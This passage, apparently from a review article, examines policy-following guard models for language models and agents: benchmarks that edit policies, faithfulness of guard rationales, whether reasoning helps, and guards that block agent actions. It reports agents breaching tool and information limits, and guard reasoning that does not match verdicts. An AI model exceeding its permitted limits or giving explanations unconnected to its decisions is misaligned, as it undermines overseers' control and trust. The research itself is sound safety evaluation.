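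The results show that a specialised guard can score well on a familiar set of rules and still respond badly when someone edits those rules. The Johns Hopkins team goes further and concludes that specialised training eroded DynaGuard's ability to read policies, but its tests don't establish this. Isolating the effect of training would have required testing the 8-billion-parameter model from which DynaGuard-8B was made, and the team instead tested a general-purpose model half that size.

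### Tying the verdict to a numbered rule

To address this, the team built a guard called LPG-4B (Latent Policy Guardrail) from Qwen3-4B. It first works out what the user wants, including any intention hidden behind role-play or a hypothetical question. It then picks out the relevant rules, checks whether the conversation breaks them, and returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the numbers of the broken rules. The researchers expect this to discourage verdicts based on general suspicion, because the model must name a rule for every unsafe verdict.

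Writing out the first two stages would take too long for live moderation, so LPG-4B replaces them with ten hidden steps, four for the user's intention and six for the rules. An ordinary language model generates a word at each step and uses it as the next input. In each hidden step, LPG-4B instead passes its internal state, a long list of numbers, through a small network and uses the result as the next input.

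The hidden steps need their own training signal because they contain no words to mark as right or wrong. The researchers also ran the model on written reasoning, and trained it so that its internal state just before the verdict would match whether the reasoning was hidden or written. Without this part of the training, accuracy fell by nearly 20 points. They also trained the hidden steps to hold enough information for the model to reconstruct a short summary of the user's intention and the relevant rules.

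The team gave each of about 40,000 training examples a newly drawn and shuffled list of rules to stop the model from learning the rules' positions. They then tested LPG-4B on GuardSet-X and on an altered version of DynaBench, the test set that DynaGuard's developers made. The altered version has the rules shuffled in half of the examples and the broken rules deleted from 30% of the unsafe ones.

| Model | GuardSet-X accuracy | Altered DynaBench accuracy | Average time per item |
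|---|---|---|---|
| LPG-4B | 96.9% | 72.2% | 0.75 seconds |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 71.8% | 1.30 seconds |
| DynaGuard-4B | 81.0% | 59.5% | 0.23 seconds |
| Qwen3-4B with thinking | 77.3% | 65.0% | 8.38 seconds |

LPG-4B averaged 84.5% accuracy and an F1 of 77.9% across GuardSet-X and the altered DynaBench, and was about 11 times as fast as Qwen3-4B with thinking. But nearly all of its lead over DynaGuard-8B comes from GuardSet-X, and LPG-4B was trained on other examples from that dataset. On the altered DynaBench it leads by 0.4 points, or two conversations if the altered set has 543 examples like the original.

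The comparison with the smaller DynaGuard is better evidence for the remedy. DynaGuard-4B's accuracy fell from 71.8% on the original DynaBench to 59.5% on the altered version, while LPG-4B's fell only from 73.9% to 72.2%. LPG-4B seems much less sensitive to these edits than DynaGuard-4B, a specialised guard of the same size.

However, the researchers didn't run LPG-4B through the two tests that exposed the faults in the other models, so the paper doesn't show how often it changes its verdict to "safe" when the broken rule is removed, or how often its verdict depends on the order of the rules. The same team designed the tests and proposed the remedy, so the guard's performance on other people's data matters. On PolicyGuardBench, which it had not seen in training, LPG-4B had an F1 of 77.9%, barely ahead of DynaGuard-4B at 77.0% and ten points behind GPT-4o.

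The design also makes the guard easier to steer but somewhat harder to interpret. With no hidden steps, accuracy on the altered DynaBench was 68.1%. Ten hidden steps raised it to 72.2%, and written reasoning reached about 73.1% but took nearly five times as long. An operator who chooses the hidden steps loses less than a percentage point of accuracy but can no longer read the reasoning. The guard still cites a rule, much as Llama Guard gives a category code, but the rule is one of the operator's own.

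### One image under several policies

Deleting rules tests only whether a moderator can become more permissive. PolicyShiftBench, the benchmark in *PolicyShiftGuard*, tests changes in both directions. It contains 2,000 questions about 265 images, so each image appears under about 7.5 different policies on average. For 262 of the images, the correct answer is "allow" under some policies and "block" under others.

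A policy for sharing pictures on social media, for example, blocks a photograph of a passport to protect the owner's privacy. A policy for a bank's identity check allows it, and blocks any picture that doesn't contain an identity document or bank card. A holiday photo without any personal details is allowed under the first policy and blocked under the second. A moderator that gives each picture the same verdict under both policies can't get all four verdicts right.

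The researchers separated facts about an image from judgements about it. Three vision-language models answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it shows a readable licence plate or has a medical purpose. The majority answer counted, and all three agreed 97.5% of the time. A program then applied each policy's rules to those facts to produce the correct verdict. Because the facts about an image stay the same, its correct verdict can change only if the policy changes.

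The benchmark's main measure, the Policy Shift Score, works like the last row of the hospital's table. For each image and area of risk, the researchers take every pair of policies that require opposite verdicts. A model gets credit for a pair only if both of its verdicts are right:

score for one image and risk area = pairs with both verdicts right ÷ all pairs with opposite correct verdicts

Suppose policies A and B allow an image and policy C blocks it. The pairs with opposite verdicts are A with C and B with C. A model that is right about A and C but wrong about B gets one of the two pairs right, or 50%. The Policy Shift Score averages these percentages across images, so an image with many policies doesn't count for more than one with few.

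The table gives averages across a half of the benchmark with policies that PolicyShiftGuard saw in training and a half with new ones.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 19.6% | 1.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2% | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6% | 20.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 39.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 57.8% | 45.5% |
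| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2% | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 76.9% | 72.1% |

Four of these models scored below the 25% expected from coin tosses because they tended to give an image the same verdict under both policies, and so got one of the two wrong. Their low scores therefore don't show that they misunderstood the images.

A model can have a high F1 even when its verdicts don't follow the policy. On the policies from PolicyShiftGuard's training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose model, had an F1 of 65.9%, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.4. But its accuracy was 50.0% and its Policy Shift Score was 2.0%. Half of the correct answers there are "block", so a model that blocked everything would have an F1 of 66.7%, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B probably blocked almost everything.

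PolicyShiftGuard-7B started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose Policy Shift Score was only 4.8%. Most of the improvement came from a first stage of ordinary supervised training on images paired with varying policies, which the researchers presented in random order. That stage alone raised the score to about 70%. A second stage used matched pairs, in which the same image appears with one policy that blocks it and one that allows it. Ordinary training would correct each answer separately. Here, an additional penalty applies unless the model's score for "unsafe" is higher under the blocking policy by at least a margin m:

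penalty = max(0, m − [unsafe score under the blocking policy − unsafe score under the allowing policy])

A model that ignores the policy gives both the same score, so it always incurs the full penalty. The second stage raised the Policy Shift Score on new policies from 57.5% to 70.4% but lowered it on familiar ones from 83.1% to 73.8%. Average F1 rose from 72.9% to 76.9%, but training on the extra examples without the penalty lowered it to 59.2%. CoPE's developers also gave the same content different labels under different policies. The two projects suggest that developers can teach a model to follow a policy by making it impossible to succeed without reading the policy.

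Even so, PolicyShiftGuard-7B's accuracy fell from 86.3% on the policies it had trained on to 69.9% on new ones, where Gemini 3 Flash Preview reached 78.3%. PolicyShiftGuard still had the higher Policy Shift Score on the new policies, 70.4% against Gemini's 55.9%, and took 0.16 seconds per item instead of about six. An operator with an unusual policy would have to decide whether total errors or failures to respond to a policy edit matter more. People who judged the images in a blind check were right 89% of the time, and none of the models came close to that overall.

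*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) varies both the policy and a small part of the image. Its benchmark, SafeEditBench, has about 60 pairs of pictures, each consisting of an unsafe picture and a copy edited to remove the offending detail, for example by replacing a weapon with a camera. Human annotators labelled every picture under five policies. All the pictures are safe under the most permissive policy, L1, while 59% are unsafe under the strictest, L5, which forbids even a kiss.

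The figures below are F1 scores, in percent, except under L1. No picture is unsafe there, so Piao and colleagues report accuracy.

| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42.4 | 0 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 0 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 68.0 | 73.4 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| SafeGuard-VL, best version | 54.2 | 23.1 | 35.9 | 72.6 | 66.2 |

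Llama Guard has a perfect score under L1, and GLM-4V-9B, a general-purpose model, has the highest score under L5. Neither result is evidence that the model followed the policy, because each model's habit happened to suit one policy. Llama Guard identified no unsafe pictures under three of the other policies. GLM-4V-9B flagged every picture under L1, and a model that flagged every picture under L5 would have an F1 of about 74%.

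QwenGuard-7B is a real example of the problem in the hospital's table. It scored 84.6% on the benchmark built around the policy it was trained on, but under L1 it wrongly flagged 84% of the pictures. Piao and colleagues also trained a model on L1 alone by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce labelled answers. The model learned to call everything safe and scored 0 under the other four policies. When they used reinforcement learning on L1 instead, the model roughly kept the scores it had before training.

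SafeGuard-VL, the guard that Piao and colleagues propose, improves on this only slightly. Its best version averaged 49.4%, compared with 48.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general-purpose model it came from. The developers of PolicyShiftGuard-7B later reported that it reached 61.7% on SafeEditBench. This is useful evidence that the model's training carries over to other policies, because a different team chose the benchmark's images and wrote the test.

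Piao and colleagues conclude that models do well under the conventional policies, L3 and L4, and badly under the strange ones. The reported scores don't fit this pattern, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B has an F1 of 37% under L3 and 70% under L5. F1 also tends to rise with the share of unsafe items, so scores under different policies aren't directly comparable, a problem that a paired score would have avoided.

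### Rules for an agent's actions

An agent can break a policy without producing any harmful text. For example, buying wine may be fine on a shopping site but forbidden in a company's purchasing system. An agent can also break a rule through a series of actions that are each allowed, such as buying items that each fit the budget but together exceed it.

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether guards notice such violations. Each of its 59,997 examples pairs one of 2,195 rules, such as "Do not click 'Delete' without a prior confirmation step", with one of 733 records of an agent using websites. The guard must decide whether the agent broke the rule. About 42% of the examples are violations.

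| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Time per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 57.5% | 0.2% | 40 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42.4% | 59.5% | 175 ms |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.8% | 86.8% | 1,238 ms |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 88.8% | 305 ms |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 90.1% | 87.6% | 23 ms |

Llama Guard 2 flagged almost nothing, while Llama Guard 4 scored as if it had flagged everything. General-purpose models did much better without any special training. PolicyGuard-4B, which Wen and colleagues trained on other examples from the benchmark, matched the larger models in a fraction of the time. When they left one type of website out of its training and tested the model on that type, its accuracy averaged 90.8%, only 2.5 points below its accuracy on familiar sites.

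These scores are encouraging, but they do not directly measure steerability. Each record appears with about 80 rules on average, so Wen and colleagues could have calculated how often a guard correctly judges the same actions against both a rule they break and one they do not, but they report only accuracy and F1. The benchmark also supplies one rule at a time, so the guard does not have to find the relevant rule in a long policy.

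PolicyGuard-4B made 1,091 errors on 12,000 test examples, and 90% of them were missed violations. It had trouble with conditional rules about scrolling, for instance, and sometimes confused clicking on a text box with typing in it. Wen and colleagues also used it to check a working agent's actions before the agent took them. It blocked 72% of the proposed actions that broke a rule, and the share of tasks that the agent completed without a violation rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. Most tasks still ended in failure or a violation, partly because blocking a bad action doesn't show the agent how to finish the task.

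### Objections to these tests

Synthetic policies may be easier to apply than real ones. Language models wrote the policies for SafeEditBench, drafted the rules for PolicyGuardBench and expanded most of those in DynaBench. Wen and colleagues removed rules that were too broad or impossible to check, and every policy in PolicyShiftBench lists what it blocks and what it allows. An operator's policy may run to many pages and forbid "inappropriate" advice without defining the word. Moderators will probably follow such policies less reliably than the benchmarks suggest.

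Some synthetic policies are also odder than anything an operator would write. Gemini generated the policies in SafeEditBench at random, and few companies would want one that treats pictures of self-harm as safe. A poor score under such a policy is weak evidence of how many mistakes a moderator would make in ordinary use. But researchers need unusual policies to tell whether a moderator applies the policy it is given or falls back on its defaults, because under a conventional policy both approaches mostly produce the same verdicts.

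Operators can avoid both problems by testing edits to their own policy. The hospital could collect 50 messages whose correct verdict changes with the new M2, run each under both versions, and count how many the classifier gets right both times. If it got 40 right, the score would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The hospital could then shuffle the rules and count how many verdicts change. This would take a reviewer perhaps an afternoon and be more informative than a more precise score on a public benchmark.

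Tests that delete rules face a different objection, because a conversation may break two rules and deleting one can leave the correct verdict unchanged. If the hospital deleted M1, its rule against personal medical advice, a patient's message about taking ten paracetamol tablets might still break a rule on overdoses. The Johns Hopkins researchers tried to prevent this by deleting every rule that the dataset labelled as broken. Their result still depends on those labels being complete, and a language model produced them.

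Missing labels probably explain only a small part of DynaGuard's 36%. On the same test, Qwen3-4B with thinking switched to "safe" in 82% of cases, which suggests that the remaining rules seldom applied. PolicyShiftBench addresses the problem more directly by having a program recompute the correct verdict from the full set of rules whenever a policy changes. This prevents errors from forgotten rules, though errors in the facts about each image can still make a verdict wrong.

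The most serious objection is that some prohibitions may be meant to hold whatever the operator's policy says. A provider could reasonably decide that no customer can switch off the ban on sexual images of children. PolicyShiftBench largely allows for this, since all of its nudity policies block the sexualisation of minors, although one makes an exception for medical and educational images. The tests that delete rules make no such allowance, so a guard that kept flagging bomb-making instructions after the rule against them was deleted would lose marks.

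This could explain some of the cases where DynaGuard kept enforcing deleted rules, because half of the examples in the first stage of its training came from conventional safety datasets. It would not justify flagging discounts after the business had decided to allow them. The paper gives one figure for all the deleted rules together, so a reader can't tell how many failures were of each kind.

The definition of steerability can allow for fixed prohibitions if the provider states them. The correct verdict is then "unsafe" if the content breaks either the fixed list or the operator's policy. An operator can still run the paired test on everything outside the fixed list. If the provider keeps the list secret, an operator whose edit has no effect can't tell whether the moderator failed to process the new rule or was built to override it.

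## Whether the stated reasons produce the verdict

A moderator's rationale is useful evidence only if it reflects what determined the verdict, and a moderator can produce sensible reasons that had no influence on its decision. For example, an operator whose policy edit has no effect might check the rationale and find that it still cites a deleted rule. The moderator then seems to be still applying that rule, but the citation alone doesn't show that the rule affected the verdict.

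### Three questions about a rationale

Three questions about a rationale are easy to confuse: whether it applies the policy correctly, whether the verdict follows from it, and whether it caused the verdict.

A moderator's rationale can justify its verdict without having affected it. Suppose a patient asks the hospital's assistant, "Should I stop taking my blood pressure tablets?" The moderator writes that the message asks whether a particular person should stop a medicine, which rule M1 forbids, and returns 1. This rationale applies M1 correctly and supports the verdict. But if the moderator returns 1 for any message that contains the words "my" and "tablets", the verdict came from those two words rather than from the rationale. The moderator would also flag "Where can I recycle the box my tablets came in?" and write some other reason for doing so.

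A person who has the message, the policy and the moderator's output can judge whether the rationale applies the policy and whether the verdict follows from the rationale. To find out what caused the verdict, they have to experiment on the moderator, because reading the rationale can't reveal this.

A rationale can also be wrong and still cause the verdict. A moderator might wrongly treat ibuprofen as a prescription medicine, exclude it from M2's exception for over-the-counter medicines, and flag the patient's question about taking it with paracetamol. This rationale is more useful to the policy's author than the correct one about blood pressure tablets, because the author can fix the error by naming ibuprofen in M2. No rewording of M1 would stop the other moderator from flagging the question about recycling.

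A rationale written after the verdict can still be faithful if it accurately describes what determined the verdict, but someone has to check that it does. SafetyAnalyst doesn't need this check for its final step, because it calculates the verdict from the listed effects.

### When the verdict contradicts the rationale

Failures are easiest to detect when the rationale and the verdict disagree. *ConsisGuard*, a May 2026 paper from researchers at Alibaba and two Chinese universities, describes two such mismatches. In under-enforcement, the rationale identifies a harm but the verdict is "safe", so harmful content gets through. In over-enforcement, the rationale identifies no harm but the verdict is "unsafe", so the moderator blocks content that its own reasoning would allow.

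The researchers use language models as judges to measure consistency. A judge gives the rationale one grade out of 10 for policy grounding, which is how correctly it applies the policy, and another for decision entailment, which is how well the verdict follows from it. The consistency score is a weighted average of the two:

consistency = λ × policy grounding + (1 − λ) × decision entailment

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets their relative importance.

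The researchers also use the score to train a guard. They give a teacher model the policy, a message and the correct verdict, and it writes a rationale for that verdict. They discard the rationales that score badly and train the guard on the rest. They then identify which attention heads (parts of the network that pass information between words) matter most for writing the rationale and which matter most for giving the verdict. They train the guard further to keep the activity of both groups, and the relationship between them, close to what they measured on high-scoring examples.

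The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter version on harmful prompts and harmful responses. F1 is in percent.

| | Consistency, prompts | Consistency, responses | F1, prompts | F1, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.02 | 8.42 | 69.9 | 68.1 |
| Trained on filtered rationales | 9.11 | 9.09 | 81.1 | 80.8 |
| Attention-head training added | 9.39 | 9.41 | 81.6 | 81.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from the filtered rationales. Training the attention heads adds about 0.3 points of consistency, which may be too small for the judge to measure reliably. The original model's own consistency score on prompts is 8.02 in one comparison and 8.39 in another, a larger difference than the extra training made. The paper charts how often each mismatch occurs, and both become rarer, but it doesn't state the rates.

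A high consistency score doesn't guarantee better verdicts. The researchers also trained a guard by direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer better answers over worse ones. That guard scored 9.65 for consistency on prompts, compared with 9.36 for ConsisGuard in the same test, but its F1 was about a point lower.

The grade for decision entailment is also less specific than its name suggests. The judge is instructed to deduct points when the rationale misses context or a type of harm, so a low grade may mean that the rationale is wrong about the message, not that the verdict contradicts the rationale. The grade also can't show whether the rationale caused the verdict, because the judge has only text to work from. For example, the moderator that reacts to "my" and "tablets" could get full marks for its answer about blood pressure tablets.

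Human annotators have measured how often the reasoning and the verdict disagree in another guard, ARBITER. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) built it from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and describe it in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. ARBITER writes the best case that a prompt is safe, the best case that it is unsafe, and a short deliberation that chooses between them. It then gives a verdict and, if the verdict is "unsafe", quotes the offending phrases. Two annotators independently read its reasoning for 200 prompts, half of them safe. In about 15% of cases, the deliberation disagreed with the verdict.

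ARBITER's training helps explain why. The base model writes the practice deliberations from the prompt, without seeing the correct label, so some of them support the wrong label. The training examples still include the correct one. Islam and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the deliberation towards the correct label, but the mismatched examples also train the model to give verdicts that its reasoning doesn't support.

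Forcing the verdict to match the deliberation would probably make ARBITER less accurate. The annotators found that the deliberation reached the correct conclusion about 80% of the time. ARBITER's error rates on the full test set imply that its verdicts would be right about 86% of the time on an even mix of safe and unsafe prompts. The verdict apparently draws on information in the prompt that the deliberation leaves out or gets wrong. This would suit an operator who only wants to block the right prompts, but about one time in seven the deliberation would mislead someone who relies on it to understand the verdict.

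The rationale may also include reasons that aren't in the operator's policy. OpenAI warns that this can happen in gpt-oss-safeguard's chain of thought. For example, the chain of thought might refer to a self-harm rule that the hospital never wrote. If the hospital showed this text to a blocked patient, the patient would be misled about the rules.

The same stray reference could give a developer a clue that the model had fallen back on a standard from its earlier training. Training the model to mention only the supplied policy, as ConsisGuard's filtering encourages, would make its stated reasons look better grounded, but it could also remove that clue without changing how the model reaches its verdict.

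### Removing the reasoning

Researchers usually test whether a chain of thought caused an answer by deleting or falsifying some of the steps, or replacing them with meaningless filler, and checking whether the answer changes. They may also change the question in a way that sways the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions the change. In 2025, Tutek and colleagues introduced a method that makes the model unlearn a reasoning step, so that it can't reconstruct the step from what it learned in training. The 2025 studies that *ConsisGuard* reviews found that rationales can be inconsistent with a model's answers or only weakly connected to them. Sprague and colleagues reported in 2025 that chains of thought bring large gains almost only in mathematics and symbolic tasks, and Na uses this result to question whether safety guards need them.

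In a June 2026 paper on a guard called LeanGuard, Dongbin Na started from GuardReasoner, a family of guards that write out their reasoning before each verdict, and removed the reasoning altogether. GuardReasoner's developers had used GPT-4o to write the reasoning for its training examples. They first trained the model to reproduce this reasoning and the verdict, then trained it to prefer reasoning that led to the correct verdict.

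Na trained two copies of a small Llama model on GuardReasoner's 127,465 examples, one to write the reasoning followed by the verdict and the other to give only the verdict. The training was otherwise identical. Na repeated the comparison with T5, an older type of language model, and also trained ModernBERT, an encoder, which reads the whole text at once and scores it without generating words. Na released the encoder as LeanGuard.

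The figures are F1 scores, in percent, averaged over three tasks: detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses, and refusals.

| Model | Parameters | With reasoning | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT | 395 million | | 82.90 |

Reasoning made no measurable difference to the Llama model. The 0.07-point gap is smaller than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 0.4 points. Reasoning made T5 much worse, but Na treats this as weaker evidence because small models of this kind can make further errors when they continue from their own imperfect text. LeanGuard scored highest while using about a hundredth of the computing power of a reasoning guard. Its score doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since ModernBERT also has a different design and newer initial training.

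The released GuardReasoner-1B, which also had the second stage of training, scored 82.05, so the full reasoning method gained at most 0.63 points over the verdict-only Llama model. Na concludes that reasoning brings no measurable improvement "at both 1.24B and 3B", but the evidence for the larger size is weaker because Na compared the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which scored 82.50, with LeanGuard and didn't train a verdict-only version of that model.

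Islam and colleagues have independent results that partly agree. They trained ARBITER's base model with and without ordinary step-by-step reasoning on three datasets and tested each version on all three. Under standard training, reasoning lowered F1 for harmful prompts in all nine combinations of training and test datasets, by 0.2 to 28.6 points.

The researchers suspected that the long reasoning kept the model from learning enough from the verdict during training. Standard training averages the error over every token, so a verdict of one or two tokens counts for little after dozens of tokens of reasoning. When they averaged the error separately for the reasoning, the verdict and the quoted phrases, the model with ordinary reasoning beat the standard model without reasoning in seven of the nine combinations.

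So training on the reasoning and the verdict together may also have held back Na's reasoning model. But Islam and colleagues didn't apply their improved training to a model without reasoning, so the whole gain may come from the better method of averaging.

### Whether the verdict comes first

Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect, because two guards can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Na therefore ran two further tests to see whether a reasoning guard's verdict is already fixed before it reasons.

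In one test, Na had the guard write its reasoning several times for the same input and took the majority verdict. This changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. Na interprets this as a sign that the reasoning justifies a verdict the guard had already reached.

But a guard whose reasoning determined every verdict could be just as stable. Someone who adds 17 and 25 several times will get 42 each time, and the answer still depends on the addition. Resampling measures the effect of random differences between chains, which may be small if the model usually makes the same argument. Resampling also can't show how often reasoning overturns the guard's initial judgement, because every sample includes some reasoning. To measure that, Na could have made the guard answer without reasoning and compared the result with its verdict after reasoning.

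The other test used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. Na trained the probe to recognise the verdict from those numbers just before the model gave it, then applied the probe near the beginning and in the middle of the reasoning. The probe's confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both near the beginning and at the end.

This is better evidence than the resampling, because it suggests that the model represents something like the final verdict early on. But it doesn't show that the verdict "is fixed before the chain is written", as Na puts it. The earliest reading came after the model had started to write, and 0.67 is far from certainty. If the figure is an average over many inputs, it could stay level while the model became more confident about some and less about others. A probe can also find information in a model without showing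 that the model uses it.

A more direct experiment would change the reasoning and keep the message and policy the same. A developer could take 100 messages that the guard flagged, replace its reasoning with an argument that each message is harmless, and let the guard give a new verdict. If 95 verdicts stayed the same, the reasoning would seem to have little effect. But the guard might have checked the false argument against the message and rejected it, as a good moderator should. The developer could separate these explanations by also testing the guard with no reasoning and with irrelevant reasoning.

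### The cost of polarised scores

Reasoning may do more harm when an operator can tolerate very few false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard's recall was 44.8% and the reasoning guard's was 10.1%. If those rates held for the service with a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, each guard would raise 9,990 false alarms. LeanGuard would catch 448 harmful messages and the reasoning guard 101.

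According to Na, a guard that has just written reasons for a verdict gives it a score very close to 0 or 1, so adjusting the threshold gives the operator little control. Rescaling the scores wouldn't help, because recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on how the guard ranks the messages.

Na cites a 2025 paper by Chegini and colleagues that found a similar pattern: reasoning improved overall accuracy in detecting safety problems but could lower recall where false alarms had to be rare. Na's own comparison is less conclusive because the reasoning guard and the encoder differ in design, so the reasoning may not account for the whole gap. A fairer comparison would have used the Llama model trained to give only a verdict.

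Na also argues that a heavier reasoning guard is not more robust to errors in the training labels. LeanGuard still performed well after Na corrupted 30% of its labels, with an F1 of 80.56%. But the experiment compared it only with a T5 model that didn't reason either, so it doesn't show how much such errors would hurt a reasoning guard.

### What fixed categories leave untested

All of Na's tests measure how well a model identifies refusals, or prompts and responses that are harmful by a conventional standard. A model can learn these distinctions from labelled examples, and Na found that a single weighted sum of the encoder's internal values separates harmful from harmless content well. Step-by-step reasoning may therefore add little.

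A guard can't have memorised how to apply a policy it has never seen, and may have to find the relevant rule, check its conditions and look for an exception. Na predicts that reasoning should help with such policies, but doesn't test one. The evidence from policy-reading classifiers is mixed. Reasoning before giving a verdict made Qwen3-4B more likely to change its verdict correctly when researchers deleted a rule, but on custom business rules DynaGuard gained almost nothing from reasoning.

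So Na's results are a good reason to skip reasoning when a guard only has to recognise familiar harms. They are much weaker evidence about the hospital's policy, where a classifier has to let M2 override M1 for two painkillers but not for ten tablets at once.

Na acknowledges that a readable rationale can be useful in an audit even if it doesn't affect the verdict. The suggested solution is to run a fast guard on every message and generate an explanation only on request. This saves money but makes the explanation's accuracy harder to establish.

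### Reasons written after the verdict

In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained LR-Guard to imitate ARBITER without writing out the reasoning. They replaced ARBITER's text with 32 artificial tokens that have no meaning in any language: eight for the case that the prompt is safe, eight for the case that it is unsafe, and 16 for the deliberation. LR-Guard processes them in a single pass, and training makes its internal states at those positions resemble ARBITER's when ARBITER writes the corresponding text.

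LR-Guard then gives its verdict and quotes any unsafe phrases. If an auditor asks for the reasoning, a separately trained component uses the saved internal states to reconstruct the three parts as ordinary text. LR-Guard never uses this text to reach or revise its verdict.

LR-Guard's design makes it much faster than ARBITER, and it was about as accurate. On one high-end graphics processor, LR-Guard took 0.5 seconds to give a verdict and quote phrases for a single prompt, or 2.8 seconds if it also reconstructed the reasoning, while ARBITER took 9.8 seconds. On test data from the same source as its training data, LR-Guard's F1 was 88.0%, 88.9% and 83.7% on the three datasets, compared with 87.2%, 89.1% and 82.3% for ARBITER.

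The reconstructed text can't have caused the verdict, because it didn't exist when the verdict was made. It could still be faithful if the hidden states caused the verdict and the text described them accurately. The evidence is fairly good for the first condition but weak for the second.

To test whether the hidden states matter, Islam and colleagues replaced one prompt's states with those from another prompt of similar length. LR-Guard generally became less confident in the correct verdict when the second prompt had the opposite label, and more confident on average when it had the same label. So the states at those 32 positions influence the verdict. But they would have this effect even if they carried only a signal for "safe" or "unsafe", without any comparison of two interpretations.

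The component that writes the explanation has access to both the prompt and the hidden states, so it could compose a plausible argument from the prompt alone. The researchers don't report testing for this, but they could do so by replacing the hidden states and then generating the explanation. If the verdict changed but the explanation still described the original prompt in the same way, it wouldn't be a faithful account of the verdict.

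Their evaluation instead measures how closely the reconstruction matches what ARBITER wrote. One annotator compared the two for 100 prompts.

| | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction keeps the case for "safe" | 89% |
| Reconstruction keeps the case for "unsafe" | 95% |
| Reconstruction keeps the deliberation | 84% |
| Reconstruction keeps all three | 72% |
| Deliberation agrees with LR-Guard's verdict | 85% |

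Even a perfect score on the first four measures would show only that LR-Guard can reproduce its teacher's reasoning. ARBITER is a different model, and its deliberations disagree with its verdicts about 15% of the time. An auditor who requested LR-Guard's reasoning would get an account that differs from ARBITER's in more than a quarter of cases, and in 15% of cases the account would not support the verdict under review. These figures are rough because they come from one annotator and 100 examples. The margin of error on the 72% is about nine points.

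The quoted phrases are easier to test than the deliberation. Islam and colleagues deleted the phrases that ARBITER had quoted from prompts it had correctly flagged, then ran it again. Its average probability of "unsafe" fell from 0.99 to between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the training and test data. The phrases therefore affect the verdict, but nobody has shown that the deliberation does.

Still, deleting "a bomb" from "How do I make a bomb?" makes the request harmless, so any competent moderator should become less confident that it is harmful. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also deleted the same number of other words and found a smaller drop in confidence. The test covers only correct verdicts, but blocked users who appeal usually think the verdict was wrong.

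For a user appealing a decision, LR-Guard's quoted phrases are probably more useful than its reconstructed reasoning, because the user only needs to compare the phrases with the rule. A policy author who wants to prevent the same error from recurring should treat the reconstructed reasoning as a guess and test it on new messages.

### Irrelevant reasons that make an agent safer

A rationale can also affect what happens after the verdict. A guard that blocks an agent's action may send the agent an explanation to help it choose a better action. An experiment with deliberately useless explanations suggests that a safer choice does not show that the agent understood the explanation.

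Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, studied guards that use a language model to predict, before an agent acts, whether the action will break a safety rule, either immediately or later in the task. In one setup, the agent can ask for a prediction and decide how to use it. In a stricter one, the guard checks every eligible action, blocks those it predicts to be risky, and returns feedback so that the agent can revise them.

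The researchers tested four agents on digital office tasks, such as publishing a report without revealing private information. They scored safety adherence by deducting points when an agent used tools, resources or information outside its permitted limits. Optional predictions had no consistent effect, changing safety adherence by between −3.4 and +2.6 points. The stricter guard raised safety adherence for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but lowered task completion for three of them, by up to 8.4 points.

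This difference suggests that the power to block actions had more effect than the information. Agents that asked for a prediction then changed their action about 90% of the time, but the change made the outcome safer in at most 20% of the cases the researchers counted for that measure.

Zhao and colleagues then tampered with the predictions that the stricter guard used. The agent and the predictor were both Qwen3.5-27B. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

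| Prediction | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None, no guard | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Meaning reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Replacing the normal prediction with irrelevant text raised safety adherence by 3.46 points and lowered task completion by 10.49 points, so the agent's understanding of the prediction can't explain all of the guard's benefit. Any interruption may make the agent more cautious, or simply make it do less. The results with reversed predictions fit this explanation, because the agent completed only 14% of its work and so had few opportunities to break a rule.

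The content of the predictions mattered mostly for finishing the task. With normal predictions, the agent completed almost as much work as it did without a guard, but with irrelevant text its task completion fell by about 12 points. An evaluation that measured only safety would have ranked the irrelevant text above the real predictions. A meaningful explanation may help an agent find a permitted way to continue without having to guess why the guard flagged its action.

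More accurate information didn't help either. The guard could try an action in the sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and report the actual result, yet safety adherence was slightly lower than with ordinary predictions. The sandbox checks one action at a time, and an agent can still break a rule several steps later.

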